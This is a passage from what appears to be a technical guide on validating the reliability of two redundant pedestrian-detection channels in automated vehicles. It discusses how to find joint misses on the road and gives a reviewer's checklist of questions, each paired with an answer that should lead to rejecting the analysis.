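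Estimating error rates without labels, as Berk (2018) proposed, does not solve this problem. In *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth*, the estimates matched the true values only in order of magnitude. That is too imprecise for A and B, which exceed their target by a factor of just 2.4.

To find joint misses on the road, the developers need evidence from outside the two channels. They can investigate collisions, near misses and driver interventions. They can also search for pedestrians whom both channels detected only at close range but who must have been visible earlier. Having people label random recordings in which neither channel reported anyone would reveal some of the rest. The developers should decide in advance how many joint misses will stop automated driving. According to Werling and colleagues, BMW has similar criteria for shutting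 down its system in areas with unexpected clusters of incidents.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer should ask the following questions and reject the analysis if the developers give any of the answers on the right.

| Question | Answer that should cause rejection |
|---|---|
| What counts as a demand and as a miss? | "We counted frames," or a definition chosen after the test |
| Did both channels face the same encounters? | "We tested them separately and multiplied the results." |
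| Who labeled the test data? | "The same vendor, using the training guideline." |
| How many joint misses did you find, and among how many single misses? | "None," without the number of single misses or an upper limit |
| Where does β come from? | "The hardware checklist," or "our previous vehicle" |
| Does the model predict the number of joint misses you counted? | "We included the weather, so the rest is independent." |
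| At what share of night and rain does the system fail its target? | "We only calculated the average." |
| How do you know that the proposed remedy will work? | "Our experts assigned the misses to that cause," without a retraining or swap test |
| Which changes require a new count? | "Only changes to both channels." |
| How would you learn of a joint miss on the road? | "The channels rarely disagree." |

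An analysis can be sound on all these points and still show that the vehicle is not safe enough. If the developers of A and B report 120 joint misses from synchronized, independently labeled encounters, the reviewer should accept their analysis but not approve the vehicle.
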